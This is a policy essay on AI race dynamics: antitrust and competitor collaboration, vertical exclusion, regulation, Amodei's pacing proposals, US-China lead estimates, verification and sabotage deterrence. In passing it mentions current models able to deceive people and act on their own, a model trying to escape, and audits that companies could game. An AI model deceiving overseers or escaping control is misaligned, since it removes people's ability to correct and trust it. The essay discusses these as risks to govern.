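In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for competition law, stated that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Most people cite this statement as the example for AI guidance to follow. A similar statement could cover information about dangerous flaws in AI models, but release dates and spending on training are much closer to what competitors may not discuss.

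A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same limitation. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, but as described it would not let them agree to slow down. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for going further. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and was considering updated guidance. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying in mid-September that nobody had asked for a meeting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and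 regulators about a broad exemption.

Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One objected to any approach that let agencies accept less competition in exchange for more safety, because the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably rules this out and because agencies might then make the same exchange for other social goals.

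The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Even the old guidelines would not have protected an industry-wide slowdown. One of their safety zones covered research collaborations that left at least three comparable independent efforts outside. A collaboration between two of five frontier developers could have met that test, but one that included all five could not.

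### How a strong firm can shut out rivals in another layer

Competition law also covers what a leading company does alone. CNAS divides the AI industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud computing), models, and applications. A chipmaker can decide which cloud companies get scarce chips first. A cloud company can invest in a model developer that then spends the money on the cloud company's services. A model developer sees which applications sell well, and can launch its own versions and give them earlier access to its next model.

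A lead in one layer of the AI industry, such as models, makes it more profitable to shut out rivals in the next, such as applications. Suppose a developer earns $20 a month from each of the 1,000 customers who use its model through a rival's coding program, and $50 a month from each customer of its own program. Cutting off the rival loses it $20,000 a month, so it needs more than 400 of those customers to switch to its own program to come out ahead. Most will probably stay with the rival's program and use another model if others are about as good, but many more will switch if the developer's model is far ahead.

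SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has created a dispute of this kind. Cursor lets programmers choose between several companies' models and competes with OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX also develops the Grok models through SpaceXAI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

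OpenAI would have an ordinary business reason not to supply Cursor, a competitor's subsidiary, because Cursor handles the models' answers and SpaceX might use them for distillation. But cutting off Cursor could also bring customers to Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. It would help to know whether OpenAI keeps supplying independent coding programs that compete with Codex, and whether it would have accepted contractual limits on SpaceX's use of the answers.

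OpenAI could probably refuse supply legally either way. American companies can generally choose whom they supply, and the few exceptions apply to monopolists. European law is stricter, but it too applies only to dominant companies, and usually only when the rival cannot do without the input. OpenAI's models would be unlikely to qualify, because Anthropic and Google are so close behind or ahead. SpaceX could also use its purchase to exclude others, by making Grok the easiest choice for Cursor's users.

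Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face combines companies at different levels of the AI supply chain. Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, and Hugging Face is where many developers publish and download open-weight models. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* reported the deal in September 2026.

Nvidia could keep this promise and still give itself an advantage. It might make models run more smoothly on its own chips than on a competitor's, or use download figures to learn early what customers want. But freely available models help Nvidia sell chips to companies that would otherwise rent a closed model, so it has good reason to keep the site popular.

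*Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) notes that the 2023 American merger guidelines warn against mergers that create a firm able to "limit access to products or services that its rivals use to compete". The FTC used this reasoning in 2021 when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors relied on. Nvidia gave up that purchase two months later. Hugging Face is probably easier to replace than Arm, since developers can publish the same files elsewhere, but they would also have to persuade users to move.

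### What regulators have done

An FTC staff report from January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue or profits, some consultation or control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services. The cloud companies also had access to technical and business information unavailable to others. FTC staff warned that such deals might make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other start-ups to get computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal.

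The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, in 2023. In 2024 it reported more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It worried that companies might restrict access to essential inputs, steer customers towards their own models or use partnerships to extend their power. But it then decided that its merger powers did not cover Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or either of the two partnerships with Anthropic, partly because a partner can influence a company without controlling it.

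American officials have given mixed signals. According to the Reuters reporter Jody Godoy, Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the exclusion of rivals from inputs and distribution at each layer was a legitimate subject for investigation. In March 2026, after Slater had left, the White House official Ryan Baasch said that concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed to "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking each other. Their rivalry is good evidence of competition between models, but little evidence of competition in the chips and cloud services the labs depend on.

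States may take a different view. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which allows separate cases starting in 2027.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Many critics think Amodei's proposal would serve Anthropic and its largest competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a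 ruse.

Companies can use safety rules against rivals in at least two ways. A developer that helps decide which tests a model must pass can influence when its competitors release theirs, as aicentral points out. Rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, and one with $100 million spends 20%.

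Lawmakers can avoid the second problem by exempting smaller companies. California's frontier AI law of 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. A start-up below either limit is exempt from those duties, but a model that is cheap to train could still be dangerous if training methods keep improving.

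The design of a speed limit matters even more. Suppose a follower is six months of full-speed progress behind the leader. If a rule makes both go at half speed for a year, the follower is still just as far behind, and would need a year at that speed to reach the leader's current position. If the rule slows only the developer at the frontier, the follower catches up by the end of the year. The frontier advances equally far in both cases, but the leader keeps its lead only under the first rule.

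A company that mainly wanted protection would therefore favour the first rule, but a company that sincerely believed its follower was careless might too, so the choice of rule would not settle the question. A leading developer would give better evidence of its motives if it supported a limit that let others catch up, or accepted thresholds set by people with no stake in the industry. The critics' explanation would look much stronger if developers slowed down, kept their prices high and did not put the savings into safety work.

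Share prices already offer a little evidence. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, which doesn't usually happen when investors expect a profitable cartel. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares, and a slowdown could hurt their chip suppliers even if it made the developers richer. The companies' private messages would be better evidence, and the plaintiffs in California may be able to obtain them if their case survives.

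## What could reduce the pressure to race?

In models of AI races, rivals hurry because winning is worth much more than losing, because they can't trust each other to hold back, or because a developer that is barely ahead would lose its lead if it slowed down. Proposals to reduce the pressure involve sharing the benefits of winning, binding every competitor to the same rules, or using a lead, a treaty or a threat to let developers proceed more cautiously.

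### Sharing the prize in advance

A competitor that will share in the gains even if it loses has less reason to take risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, a leader ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of only 0.4 when coming second is worth half as much as winning. When coming second is worth three quarters as much, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

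In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profit that amounts to a sizeable share of world output. Making the promise costs a company little, because it will probably never earn that much. If a clause took half of any profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, a company that made a $3 trillion profit in a year would give away $900 billion and keep $2.1 trillion.

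The clause would probably do more to spread the benefits of AI than to slow a race. The money would go to humanity as a whole, so a company that came second would still get almost nothing. In the two-team model, the pressure to race depends on how second place compares with first, so shrinking the first prize doesn't reduce the pressure if the second prize is zero. A government that feared military defeat would care even less about a rival company's donations.

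No frontier developer has publicly adopted the clause, but OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. The nonprofit may still get a great deal of money, but the change suggests that a company can rewrite such a promise as large profits become more likely.

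OpenAI's 2018 charter addresses racing more directly, with a promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise could help when a race is most dangerous, with two developers nearly level and close to AGI, because the leader could slow down without worrying about the runner-up.

However, OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and developers tend to think they are safer than their competitors. It would also work out the terms case by case, so a rival cannot count on its help. OpenAI and Anthropic were close together for much of 2026 and both say they put safety first, but they kept competing.

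### Rules that bind every developer

A company that slows down because the law requires it does not fall behind rivals bound by the same law. Gan's estimates suggest that a common limit on speed would reduce risk far more than one careful lab could. Existing laws mostly require safety checks rather than limit speed. Illinois has a law requiring audits of frontier developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Since then it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

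Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment, whereas in Europe it could lose the right to sell its model.

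Even binding laws of this kind cover only part of the race. The EU's rules mainly apply to models that companies offer on the European market, so an American developer could still use an unreleased model at home to help build the next one. Audits may also be easy to pass. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how to set requirements for a risk report that a determined company could not game.

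David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks existing liability law gives developers a reason to be careful. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, and said they faced huge claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability does make developers consider harm to people outside the company, including those who never bought the product. But a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so lawsuits do least to deter the largest disasters.

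In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would also limit the speed of AI development. One limit would be a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The developer could presumably keep using its older models in the meantime, so research would slow down without stopping.

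Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted only 14 days. Anthropic said it might lengthen the wait over time. A longer wait could slow its progress considerably, since the non-profit evaluator METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. One would expect a company to choose a shorter wait when its rivals have made no such promise.

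In another case, Anthropic accepted a longer delay, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said the extra time had helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems. It had just listed its shares, so it now has to justify such delays to public investors too.

### Amodei's three steps

In his original essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping research. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in ways worth studying. Current models can do both, and he argued that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

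The first of the Anthropic co-founder's three steps would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes evaluators with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised the same.

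Amodei compared the evaluators to the examiners who supervise banks from inside. Aditya Sinha replied in The New Indian Express (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*) that bank examiners work for the regulator, while Anthropic's evaluators are invited in by the company they are checking. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but said that neither company had given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because they had trade secrets to protect. A law could solve the problem Sinha raised by letting a public body appoint the evaluators, but the companies would still have reasons for secrecy.

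The second step was for developers in democratic countries to coordinate, which might require an antitrust waiver. The third was for those countries' governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The steps could overlap, but the second could gain only limited time without the third.

### How much time a lead can buy

The Standard's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow AI development only within the lead their companies have over China. Suppose American developers working at full speed would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months, and Chinese developers would reach it nine months later. If the Americans slow down and take 21 months, both reach it at the same time. However the Americans spread the slowdown, they gain at most nine months, the length of their lead.

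ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about nine months. It starts from the average gap of about seven months between public models and adds two months because American companies keep their best models private for longer. That is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for, so he paired slowing down with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures against distillation and model theft. The Indian Express reports that he wanted to widen the lead over the next three to five years, which would also leave more room to negotiate limits later.

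Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have world-class researchers but are held back by a shortage of computing power. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the American labs should have a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation.

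These estimates suggest that China would also slow down if the United States did, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount, halving American developers' computing power would shorten their lead by only about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that limits on American developers would slow China down.

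The estimate for distillation is the weakest part of this reasoning because it rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. The benefit of distillation may also already be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. The defences hide Claude's reasoning, but a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a competitor could train its own model on those actions.

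American companies could also keep developing at full speed but release their finished models later. If learning from American models saves Chinese labs six months, an extra six-month delay could set those labs back about as much as it sets back the American companies' customers. But this would not slow the growth of AI capabilities.

### The replies from Washington, Beijing and researchers

Trump rejected the proposal within two days. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail and said only China was happy about attempts to restrain AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried regulation would make the US lose the race to China, though he wanted technology companies to lead on safety. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that Congress was divided and that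 Sacks suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

Sam Altman sided with Amodei, arguing that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, and said the industry needed government help with international coordination. Sinha pointed out that an endorsement without a specific speed doesn't commit the endorser to anything. He also reported that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs.

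In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the winning company suggested it. Amodei accepted in his follow-up essay that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Mowshowitz instead criticised Amodei for not explaining why he believes AI can be built safely, which is part of his reason for opposing a pause.

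In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers called for the United States to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international agreement, according to IFP.

Chinese commentators saw the plan as an attempt to keep China behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A Fudan University commentary, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), had expressed suspicion about an earlier call by Anthropic in June, noting that it came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares.

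Amodei made these replies easier to write by describing a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci cited research in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He suggested talking about what both sides could lose.

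### What an agreement between states would have to verify

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements with China and moving on to harder ones. The harder agreements require each side to know more about what happens inside the other's laboratories.

| Agreement | What each side would need to check |
|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | Whether the other's models refuse dangerous requests |
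| Testing before release | Whether developers ran the tests and reported them honestly |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | How much AI contributes to research on the next model |
| A full pause | That nobody is training a stronger model in secret |

Outsiders can partly check the first of these by questioning a public model. The speed limit is much harder to check. Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles that satellites could count. Sinha replied that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were much harder to detect.

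Inspectors might count chips and measure electricity use, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. That would probably require access to a company's records or monitoring equipment inside its data centres, and a spy could learn a lot from either. IFP thinks the two governments should use their AI dialogue to prepare verification methods before they need them, and to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress.

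Dialogue between the US and China has made a modest start. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit how fast either side develops AI. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place or what came of it.

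### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that cannot agree on limits might still restrain each other through threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then attack its data centres with cyberweapons or even missiles. If every state expects sabotage, none gains by trying to dominate the others.

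The threat of being stopped has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a bid for dominance costs $500 billion and would bring $5 trillion if it succeeded. If rivals are 95% likely to stop it, the expected return is $250 billion, half the cost. If they are only 80% likely to stop it, the expected return is $1 trillion and the bid is worth trying. The break-even point is 90%, and it rises to 99% for a prize of $50 trillion.

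Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubted that spies could tell when a rival was getting close to superintelligence. They might count chips and miss a breakthrough that came from a better method, or the decisive progress might happen between reports. A false alarm might also lead a state to attack a harmless project.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised the problem of escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a state that attacks first, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, to stop something that may never happen. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay a project that has copies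 of its work elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that nuclear deterrence has also had to work without perfectly clear red lines. But nuclear powers had little doubt about whether a bomb had gone off. States may well try to sabotage each other's AI projects, whether or not anyone recommends it, but it is much less certain that fear of sabotage would make them slow down rather than hide and protect their projects better.

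### Where the measures conflict

Export controls can give American developers time to be careful, but they may make China less willing to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which raised the possibility that China would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals reacting this way, so a state that widens its lead to slow down safely may provoke an attack.

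Sinha makes a related criticism using Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the further behind a follower is, the more it has to fear a catastrophe before it will pause. Sinha concludes that convincing China of the danger would do more than restricting its chips, yet Amodei wrote much more about chips than about sharing information on incidents.

But sharing information can also help rivals. Evidence that a model tried to escape could convince a sceptical government, but the details might help that government's developers catch up. Yet a company that locks down its research to keep out spies makes it harder for a foreign inspector to confirm that it has slowed down. Complete openness, which removes the contest in Gan's model, would give away the lead that Amodei wants to use.

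It is also hard to believe a country's promises to share the gains from AI while it withholds chips. The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips step by step as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to an agreed limit. Each shipment would give China a reason to continue with the agreement, but it would shorten the American lead, and the United States could not take the chips back if China broke the agreement.
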